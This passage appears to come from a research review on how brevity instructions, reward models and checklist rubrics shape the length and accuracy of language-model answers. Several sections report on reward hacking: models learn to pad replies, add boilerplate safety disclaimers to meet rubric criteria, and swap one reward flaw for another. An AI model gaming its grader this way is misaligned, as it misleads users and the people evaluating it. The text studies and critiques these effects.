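### Questions about government services

For some questions, a mistake or an omission could cost the asker money. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, worked with NASA researchers to test models on questions about benefits, taxes, visas and other public services. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK, the British government's website. They ran seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500.

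A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then split each reply and each reference answer into separate claims. All 11 models tested made more claims than the reference answers did. The average surplus ranged from 5.4 claims for Gemini 3 Flash to 16.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5.2 at 14.2. The models declined to answer in at most 1.4% of cases, including replies that only pointed out a mistaken assumption in the question.

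The surplus isn't a count of unneeded facts, as the researchers' accuracy score makes clear. It combines precision $P$, the share of the reply's claims that the reference answer supports, with recall $R$, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median score of 0.92. Recall can't exceed 1, so a reply with that score must have a precision of at least 0.86, meaning that the reference answer supported at least 86% of its claims. Replies averaged nearly 17 more claims than the reference answers, so most of the extra claims probably weren't new material. Some may have been repetition, which Majithia and colleagues noticed in the longest replies, along with loosely related information. The small model may also have counted too many claims as supported.

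The researchers repeated the test after showing each model three sample questions with answers in the style of GOV.UK. Six models then made fewer claims on average, and five of the six scored lower on accuracy. The Open Data Institute concluded that when "we make it say less, it sometimes gets more things wrong". That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is weak. The five models' average scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.05. The samples may also have changed more than the length of the replies, since the researchers didn't ask the models to be brief. And the score favors longer replies, because recall counts supported claims without checking whether they repeat each other. Against a reference answer with ten facts, a reply that made the same correct claim ten times would get full marks. A model that stopped repeating itself could therefore lose points even if its replies improved.

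People who use government AI assistants seem to like short answers. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports on two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. Participants said that the assistant's clear, concise answers helped them decide what to do next. They were describing one assistant, though, and didn't compare it with a wordier version.

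### When brevity makes answers worse

Researchers at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found that asking for short answers can make models more likely to repeat falsehoods. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) turned material from satirical websites such as The Onion into 876 serious-sounding questions in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two governments.

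Each question came with either a neutral instruction, such as to answer the user's questions, or one that also asked for a concise, brief or very short answer. Three language models voted on whether each reply passed. If the question assumed something made up, a reply that treated it as real failed. The reply could pass by saying, for example, that the event never happened or that the model didn't know of it. If the question was reasonable and only the original answer was a joke, the reply passed unless it presented the joke as fact, even if its answer was otherwise wrong.

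Of the 17 models, 11 did significantly worse when instructed to be brief, by up to 20%, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, the company's post on the results, has the heading "System instructions dramatically impact hallucination rates". This heading fits the worst cases better than the whole set, because the other six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before.

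Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves too little room to reject a false claim properly, but a rejection can be short. If Ada asks, "Why does the library close at six today?", then "It doesn't, it closes at five" corrects her mistake in a few words. "Short-staffing" is even shorter, and it looks more like what she asked for. A model told to answer briefly may therefore supply the requested information without questioning the assumption behind the question. The researchers didn't test telling a model both to be brief and to correct false assumptions, so we don't know how much that would help.

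### When brevity makes answers better

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) reports almost the opposite, that limiting reply length raised large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points. The number is correct but applies to a small and unusual set of problems.

Hakim first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of these problems, small models did better on average than large ones, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Hakim suspected that the large models were talking themselves into mistakes, and tried shorter replies on those 115 problems only. The limit was 50 words for mathematics and 10 words for reading comprehension. Four larger models went from 40.2% correct to 66.5%, while three small ones slipped from 84.4% to 81.3%. The effect varied a good deal between tests:

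| Test | Small models' lead, no limit | Small models' lead, brief replies |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.1 points | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) | 23.5 | 24.3 |

A negative number means the larger models scored higher. BoolQ was the exception, and Hakim's explanation is that its questions require the model to combine several sentences of a passage, so the extra writing helps. When the instructions allowed only the final answer and no reasoning, accuracy fell for both groups of models.

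Hakim picked problems on which large models had done badly, so those models had a lot of room to improve. Some of their failures were probably accidents of the prompt's wording, and almost any new wording would have fixed a few. A fair check would have included a reworded prompt that didn't ask for brevity.

The other 1,370 problems could also change the result. If brevity had no effect on them, a gain of 26.3 points on 115 problems would raise accuracy on the full set by only 2 points. If brevity lowered accuracy on them by 2.2 points, the overall gain would disappear. A small loss is quite possible, because on most of them the large models' usual way of answering had worked at least as well as the small models'.

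Part of the improvement may also come from the grading. On the ARC-Easy problems, the small models scored 71 points higher than the larger ones, so the larger models can't have got more than 29% right, which is surprisingly low for school science questions. Software picked out the final answer from each reply, and it may have made more mistakes with long replies that mentioned several options. If so, some of the larger models' correct answers were marked wrong. Wordiness would still be a problem, since a hurried reader could make the same mistake, but this part of the improvement wouldn't show that brevity improved the models' thinking.

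### Why the two results don't conflict

The GSM8K problems Hakim used each have a number as the correct answer, and once the model has found it, further text can only distract from it or introduce a mistake. But many of Le Jeune and colleagues' satirical questions have no correct answer of the kind they ask for, so the model has to reject part of the question. A short reply makes it easier to leave out that rejection.

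Both studies also used material chosen to bring out a weakness. The satirical questions test whether models repeat false stories, and Hakim's 115 problems are ones that large models had already failed. Neither study measures how an instruction to be brief affects answers to an ordinary mix of questions.

Poddar and colleagues come closer to that, although their models are older. Across five sets of mostly factual questions, adding "Answer briefly" shortened replies by about 38%, and asking for only the minimal answer shortened them by about 60%. When asked how many meters 29 cm is, one model normally explained how to convert units, but with the minimal instruction it replied "0.29". The short replies generally matched the reference answers better, but the study measured this by overlap in wording. Because the reference answers were also short, a reply could score higher just by dropping extra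 words. The measure would also miss many factual mistakes, since a reply can share most of its words with the right answer and still get the key fact wrong.

What a model cuts seems to matter more than how much it cuts. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of trimming answers to the hardware questions. The first was a single instruction to remove redundancy while keeping different solutions. In the second, models split a draft into solutions and surrounding text, debated which solutions to keep, and then decided which surrounding text to keep, shorten or delete. The table shows how much of the accepted solution remained after trimming, for the two models with published results.

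| Model | Untrimmed draft | Single instruction | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 56.5% | 54.3% | 59.4% |

The single instruction lost some of the accepted solution, while the longer procedure did slightly better than the draft. Across all four models, that procedure reduced the number of solutions per answer from 4.0 to 2.5 and the surrounding text by 31%. The differences in the table are small, and the procedure needs many more model calls, so it would be expensive to run on every question.

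An instruction such as "answer in a few words" tells a model to leave out the library fines, but it doesn't tell the model to keep the closing time or correct a mistaken question.

Brevity may harm current models' answers less than these experiments suggest. The older models did most of their reasoning in the reply, so a word limit also limited how much they could work out. Many newer models reason in separate text before they reply, and limiting the reply doesn't necessarily shorten that reasoning. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately left such models out and expected them to fail in different ways. Some models also let users or developers set how wordy replies are. Borisov and colleagues mention these settings, but their leaderboard has separate results only for reasoning on and off, so it doesn't show how much the settings shorten replies or whether the shorter replies leave out anything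 the asker needed.

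## Does training on human preferences reward padding?

Training on human preferences is one likely source of a model's habitual wordiness, which settings can then adjust. This training uses a reward model, whose scores predict which of two replies a person would pick. If one reply scores $d$ points higher, its predicted chance of being picked is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. This rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

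Suppose every 100 extra words add 0.2 to a reply's score, whatever the words say. If two replies are equally good and one is padded with 300 words, the padded one scores 0.6 higher. It then wins about 65% of the time instead of 50%, since $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$ is about 0.65. The bonus can also outweigh a real difference in quality. A reply whose content is worth 0.5 points more wins 62% of the time at equal length, but only 48% of the time if the weaker reply has 300 extra words.

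Training can turn this modest advantage into a strong habit. Developers usually include a penalty, with strength $\beta$, that keeps the model close to its starting behavior. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes reply $y$, the highest-scoring model under this penalty writes it with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the model starts out writing only two replies, the short one and the padded one, equally often. At the training optimum with $\beta = 1$, it writes the padded one 65% of the time, as often as labelers would pick it. With $\beta = 0.2$, that rises to 95%. Researchers often use even smaller values, though real training runs stop before they reach the optimum.

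The formula doesn't distinguish padding from useful material. If the 300 words contained something Ada needed, the extra 0.6 points would be justified. So evidence that training rewards length isn't enough to show that it rewards padding.

### Do labelers favor breadth because they aren't the asker?

A labeler who reads "When does the library close today?" doesn't know whether the asker wants to return a book, study this evening or come back on Saturday, so a page covering all three looks safer than a line covering one. But each real asker has one purpose and has to read past the material for the other two. The labeler is also reading as part of a job, so a long reply doesn't keep them from an errand.

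This argument, which is not an empirical finding, also assumes that labelers ignore reading time. A labeler who weighted each possible purpose by its likelihood and counted reading time against a reply would choose much as a good answerer would. If the argument is right, people rating replies to their own questions should favor length less than people rating replies to someone else's.

A rough comparison of published figures suggests that people judging replies to their own prompts favored length about as much as paid annotators did, contrary to the prediction. In WebGPT, a data set in which paid annotators compared answers to other people's questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type their own prompts and vote between two replies, a language model following a rule that favors length reproduced 57.1% of the votes. The figure was 57.7%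 for PRISM, a data set where people also rated replies to their own prompts.

The check is weak because the questions, the replies and the way of measuring length all differed. Many Chatbot Arena visitors are also trying out models rather than using them for something they need done, which makes them somewhat like labelers. In a better test, the person who asked the question and a stranger would rate the same pair of replies.

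*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers a simpler explanation: people find complex answers hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness. This would affect both askers and labelers. The explanation also fits the experiment in which long explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What a reward for length alone achieved

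The best-known early evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They trained versions of Llama 7B on three data sets: WebGPT, technical forum answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and conversations with automatically generated preferences (RLCD). Replies grew longer on all three. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped replies by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores within each group.

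They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content completely. For a reply of length $\ell$ and a target length $L$, the reward was

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

A set of simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, compared the trained models' replies with those of the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer reply won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
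| Average tokens before and after ordinary training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins after ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins for the longest of eight untrained replies | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone reproduced nearly all of the measured improvement. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may simply have liked long replies. But on WebGPT the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary one, and won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave a higher average, 141 tokens, but no improvement. The researchers suspect that the penalty for diverging from the starting model kept the model from repeating itself, so it had to reach the target length by being more descriptive,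 which would make some of the added text useful.

A slight preference for length in the data became a strong one in the reward models. On WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models learned little from most pairs and made confident predictions mainly where length favored one answer. When they were confidently wrong, it was usually because the shorter answer had won.

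Length still grows in this way with newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's replies, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method that rescales the rewards left the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the model's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 92.8. The model evidently didn't need the extra tokens to improve on that benchmark, which is better evidence of padding than growth in length alone.

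### Exaggerating one feature at a time

Long replies usually differ from short ones in content too, so comparing them doesn't isolate padding. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the version each of four reward models scored higher.

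The table shows how often the reward models disagreed with people, before and after extra training meant to correct them. The first figure for length is an upper limit implied by the overall average of 39.4%.

| Exaggerated feature | Disagreement with people | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Length | under 44% | 3.4 points lower |
| List formatting | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Jargon | over 50% | 17.1 points lower |
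| Agreement with the user | 40.6% | 44.4% |
| Vagueness | over 50% | 22.8 points lower |

On jargon and vagueness, the reward models predicted people's preferences no better than a coin toss, which would produce 50% disagreement. They agreed with people much more about lists, which both often preferred. The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. Three language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also differed from people, most of all on length and vagueness.

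Across the five features, the exaggerated version had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so people mildly disliked these features once the researchers had isolated them. The training data may partly explain why the reward models favored them. When only one reply in a training pair used a list, people had picked it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The reward models may have exaggerated a slight preference in the data, as with length.

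The result for vagueness is the most worrying for answer congruence. The vague versions made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, so they were close to non-answers. One sample reply to a question about the benefits of exercise includes the claim that it "supports health". The human judges hadn't asked the questions themselves, but they chose vague replies much less often than the reward models did. This is some evidence against the idea that labelers favor breadth, although a reply can cover several purposes without being vague.

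The result for length is harder to interpret. In the paper's sample pair, the longer reply is inflated, but it also adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, which could help someone planning a routine.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which a reply with an exaggerated feature always lost. This helped a lot with vagueness and jargon but hardly at all with length. On lists and on agreeing with the user, the models' preferences moved slightly further from people's. The models had not favored either feature more than people did, so training them to avoid both overcorrected.

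### Reward models that penalize length

Some developers have since overcorrected for the preference for length and reversed it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they had Llama 3.1 8B produce a short correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). The wordier version had about 300 words of padding, as in the Bradley-Terry example.

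If length had no influence, a reward model would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long. The oldest of the five, a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually picked it when it was long. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for wordiness, did worse when the correct answer was long, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above it.

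A lower score for the wordy version is reasonable because the 300 words add nothing to the solution, but the deduction shouldn't outweigh correctness. If the rewriting introduced errors into some of the long versions, part of the deduction was justified. Fein and colleagues tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them, and companies seldom publish the reward models behind their chatbots. Still, a reversal like this could be one reason newer models aren't consistently wordier than older ones.

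The same reward models also penalized caveats. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the caveat than with it. Such a caveat isn't padding if it gives Ada a reason to ring the library.

### Correcting for length without losing content

Researchers have tried to correct for length at nearly every stage of training.

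| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Length penalty | Subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token |
| Balanced data | Discard training pairs until longer replies no longer win more often |
| Two scores (ODIN) | Train one score to follow length and another to ignore it, then keep the second |
| Later calibration | Estimate the typical reward at each length and subtract it |
| Curve fitting (FiMi-RM) | Learn how reward varies with length, then retrain the reward model not to follow that curve |
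| Removing a direction | Find the internal difference between long and short replies and subtract it |

The last method is Fein and colleagues' own. A reward model represents each reply internally as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists separately for long and short correct answers and took the difference. Removing that component made length matter less on the mathematics problems, and the average score on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

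Curve fitting comes from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which found that reward rises steeply with length for short replies, then flattens, and in some cases dips slightly for very long ones. The constant 0.2 points per 100 words in the earlier example is therefore a simplification. The paper also points out that accuracy can be a misleading measure of reward models, because the longer reply was preferred in 58% of its test pairs, and a model could get all of those right by length alone.

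We would also expect the curve to flatten if length often reflects real quality. Expanding "No" to "No, it closes at five" adds four words that tell Ada everything she needs, while the next four words are likely to add much less. A 2025 study by Zhengyu Hu and colleagues found that part of the link between length and preference comes from the information that longer replies contain. Singhal and colleagues also accept that length may be legitimate to reward, but they were concerned that training improved so little else.

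Removing all influence of length can therefore remove useful content. Yuyan Bu and colleagues tested this in 2025 on prompts for which annotators had preferred the longer reply. Balancing the data or using two scores more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on these prompts. A chatbot trained with balanced data wrote replies averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. Compared with an ordinarily trained chatbot, it lost 45% of the time, won 25% and tied the rest. A reward model that gave length a different weight for each prompt worked better. The chatbot trained with it beat the ordinary one 37% of the time and lost 28%, and its replies averaged 228 tokens instead of 261.

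Balancing also worked well on the forum data, where Singhal and colleagues' balanced version averaged 148 tokens, against 257 for ordinary training, and won 57% of the comparisons. On WebGPT, however, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The forum data may have contained other signs of quality that were easy to learn, so the reward model didn't have to rely on length.

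### A length penalty with side effects

A length penalty subtracts as much for a token that answers the question as for one that pads the reply. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what else changes when developers apply such a penalty. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chatbot, against one of the newer reward models from Fein and colleagues' tests. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a reply, depending on the version. They trained each version four times, for 600 steps each time, and then tested the models on questions they hadn't trained on.

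| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence in right against wrong answers (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The larger penalty shortened replies by a sixth. Accuracy on open trivia questions fell by 15 points, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice questions would have missed the drop. The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell, as stated confidence rose by only 4 points. Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

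Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that training stops exploiting one flaw in the reward and starts exploiting another. They argue that a model trained to be brief drops its hedges first because hedging takes words and reward models score confident answers higher. They didn't measure whether the reward for confidence drove the change. They also didn't count refusals, which could have lowered accuracy, though they think this is unlikely.

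Results also varied a lot across the four runs with the larger penalty, and the 95% interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. With the smaller penalty, the changes were too small to be clear. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average reply, perhaps because the researchers cut replies off at 256 tokens during training, so there was little excess length to remove. The larger penalty pushed replies well below their original length, so it probably removed more than padding. The experiment covers one small model and one reward model. A penalty might do less harm to a model whose replies had doubled in length.

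### Why tests on fixed replies can miss the harm

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies. They might measure how often it ranks the better reply first and whether its scores still rise with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply in the set.

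Their proof uses a simple example. A reward model adds up three features of a reply: its length, its confidence and its true quality. The correction removes length from the sum. When developers then train a chatbot, the correction changes the average quality and confidence of its replies by

$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})}{\beta}$$

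The covariances measure how the features vary together in the replies of the chatbot before training. A positive covariance between length and quality means that its longer replies tend to be better, and a negative one means that they tend to be worse. With $\beta = 1$, four chatbots could respond to the same correction like this:

| Length and quality | Length and confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence |
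|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Every row has the same reward model, correction and fixed test replies, so the test results are also the same. Yet the correction improves the chatbot in the first two rows and harms it in the last two. Its effect depends on whether the chatbot's own long replies contain padding or content, which can't be determined from replies collected elsewhere. If a chatbot hedges in its longer replies, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and the correction raises confidence, as it did in the experiment.

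The proof shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common, so Lamparth and colleagues also retested the calibration method. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among replies to the same prompt, however, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The second result is the relevant one for a chatbot choosing among possible replies to Ada's question, because it compares those replies only with each other. When the researchers used one calibrated reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. For the other four reward models, it changed by less than a percentage point.

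They then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models and similar training methods. Five made results worse in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better results from the trained or selected replies but didn't measure enough side effects to rule out substitution. The other 13 didn't isolate or measure the effect on those replies. None reported enough evidence to certify a clean success, but that standard is demanding, and a method that misses it hasn't necessarily failed. Two of the five failures were found in the researchers' own retests. One of these involved Fein and colleagues' method, which improved results for four of five reward models.

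Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different chatbots or select their replies, then measuring the replies' correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). These checks would reveal an error such as a wrong closing time, but they could still miss that the correction had removed useful material. Suppose Ada asks which bus gets her to the library by half past five, and the chatbot replies, "The number 12." That reply is correct, short and suitably confident, even if an earlier version of the model would have warned her that the library closes at five.

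## Does grading against a checklist reward over-answering?

Developers who think of the bus question in advance can put the closing time on its checklist, so that a model loses points for leaving out the warning. They have no such control with a reward model. But the usual way of scoring a checklist also favors long replies. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The divisor depends only on the rubric, so it doesn't grow when the model writes more.

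The reward therefore measures recall (the share of the needed content that the reply includes) but not precision (the share of the reply's content that is needed and correct). This is why the page on hours and fines got full marks on Ada's checklist, and why a ten-page history of the library would too if it mentioned the same facts.

An extra sentence can raise the score by meeting another criterion. It can lower the score only by breaking a criterion that forbids something, such as making incorrect statements, and the reply can lose those points only once. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine requiring particular content and one forbidding errors, so that a true but irrelevant sentence never lowers the score. Suppose also that each extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a new requirement and a 10% chance of containing an error. While the reply is free of errors, the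 expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.01, so adding a sentence doesn't change the expected score. After the first error, further errors don't lower the score, so each new sentence raises the expected score by 0.01.

Longer replies score higher in practice. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) varied how wordy replies were while keeping the cases and rubric the same. The score, which normally runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters.

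### What rubric training did to medical answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. One language model graded the replies during training, and three stronger ones (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results. This let the researchers distinguish the grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubrics.

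GPT-4o-mini often made mistakes as the grader. Early in training, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria (by weight), and by the end they rejected 65%. GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave full credit when the reply met only half of a criterion, or credited a point the reply never stated. In about a fifth of the mistakes the researchers classified, it had checked little more than whether the text was on the right topic. A grader like that could credit the paragraph on how libraries set their hours.

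A better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made far fewer mistakes, but the replies still grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into two main types. Presence-based criteria require the reply to contain something, such as at least three symptoms, while absence-based criteria require it to avoid something, such as made-up eligibility rules. The shares in the table are of the rubrics' total weight, not the number of criteria.

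| Criteria | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Specific facts | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other limits and prohibitions | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The biggest rise was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer by telling the reader to see a doctor. The small drop for absence-based criteria came from those that set limits or prohibitions. Replies met the criteria against incorrect statements slightly more often, even though they contained more incorrect claims on average.

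The three stronger models preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's reply on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

The researchers still told the judges without the rubric to rate conciseness and relevance, among other things, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate reply. This built in part of the preference for the original model. The researchers also didn't ask people to compare the replies. The lower rating for factual correctness is more worrying, because it isn't a matter of taste.

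Mahmoud and colleagues found that, as training went on, replies to the same prompt that met more presence-based criteria also tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.53. Absence-based criteria had no such link with length. The researchers describe the link as correlational, and they didn't test whether changing the balance between the two types of criteria would stop replies from getting longer.

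They repeated the analysis on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. The smaller drop probably comes from the questions themselves rather than from HealthBench's rubrics, which give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight. The model had learned from the other rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings saw no rubric.

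### Adding up criteria or giving one overall score

NAVER, a South Korean technology company, ran a more direct test while developing a medical model, as its KMed team reports in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). The team trained two versions with the same kind of rubrics. For one, the grader checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the results. For the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single overall score. These are the results after 200 training steps:

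| | Criteria added up | One overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Desired criteria met during training | 89.6% | 72.9% |
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

Adding up the scores for each criterion made the final answers about twice as long. The team suggests that an overall score stops rising once meeting another criterion no longer changes the grader's general view of the reply, whereas the sum keeps rising until the reply has met every criterion. If so, the incentive to over-answer comes partly from adding up the scores, not only from what is on the checklist. The team trained most of its versions only once, but a twofold difference in length is large.

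The adjusted scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the size of the length deduction. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that OpenAI's adjustment for HealthBench Professional subtracts about 0.03 per 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. They instructed their own medical system to cut wordiness but never content, and its average reply fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. That should have reduced the deduction by about 0.047, but the score rose by only 0.011. The shorter replies therefore probably met fewer criteria, though differences this small could be noise. Cruz and Rey-Blanco warn that a length deduction can penalize caveats and warnings that a patient needs.

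Rubric training doesn't always make replies longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the original model's answers averaged 683 tokens, compared with 425 after training with rubrics written by people and 364 after training with the paper's own rubrics. The formula allows padding, but how much appears must also depend on the rubrics, the starting model and the training setup.

### How FORK scores precision

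Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, propose a reward called FORK that takes account of unneeded sentences. A flat length penalty, which made one small chatbot much less accurate on trivia questions, charges the same for every token. FORK tries to charge only for material that is unneeded or wrong. A language model carries out most of the steps:

1. It splits the reply into units of about one sentence each, leaving out greetings and headings.
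2. It checks which criteria the reply meets. The weighted share is the recall $R$, the same as the ordinary rubric reward.
3. For each criterion the reply meets, it finds the units responsible. Each criterion has one point of credit, divided equally among those units, and a unit's credits from different criteria add up.
4. It sets a minimum credit for this particular reply. Units below the minimum count as unnecessary, as do later units that only repeat an earlier one.
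5. It checks separately whether each unit is factually correct.

The precision $P$ is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. FORK combines precision and recall in one score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$, precision and recall count equally, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. The score is low if either one is low. If a reply has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55, while $F_1$ is 0.18. When Ryu and colleagues trained with the ordinary average instead, recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%.

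Suppose Ada asks whether the library closes at six and gets a three-sentence reply. The reply makes clear that the library doesn't close at six and gives the closing time, but it leaves out tomorrow's hours. On the same checklist as before, tomorrow's hours carry 0.3 of the total weight of 2.0.

| Unit | Credit for "not six" | Credit for the closing time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it closes at five." | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
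| "So it will already be shut at six." | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Late books cost twenty pence a day." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the grader sets the minimum at 0.6, only the first of the three true sentences is necessary, so precision is 1/3. Recall is 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85, which makes the FORK reward 0.48. The first sentence alone has the same recall but a precision of 1, so its FORK reward is 0.92. The ordinary rubric reward is 0.85 for both replies.

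The grader has to adjust the minimum to the question. If Ada had asked for the opening hours on every day of the week, seven sentences might share the credit for a single criterion, at 0.14 each. With a minimum of 0.6, the grader would then wrongly count all seven as unnecessary.

### FORK and its rivals

Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7B model on the same collection of medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues, and compared FORK with several other remedies:

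- OnlineRubrics adds new criteria during training by comparing the current model's replies with the original model's.
- Universal rubrics add two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the reply to be needed and the other requiring every claim to be correct.
- Reweighting increases the weight of the existing absence-based criteria.
- Holistic preference drops the sum. A grader weighs coverage, correctness and necessity, then decides whether the reply is better than the original model's.
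- Three variants of FORK measure precision differently. The grader judges each unit's necessity directly, or uses criteria written for each prompt, either before training or afresh at each step.

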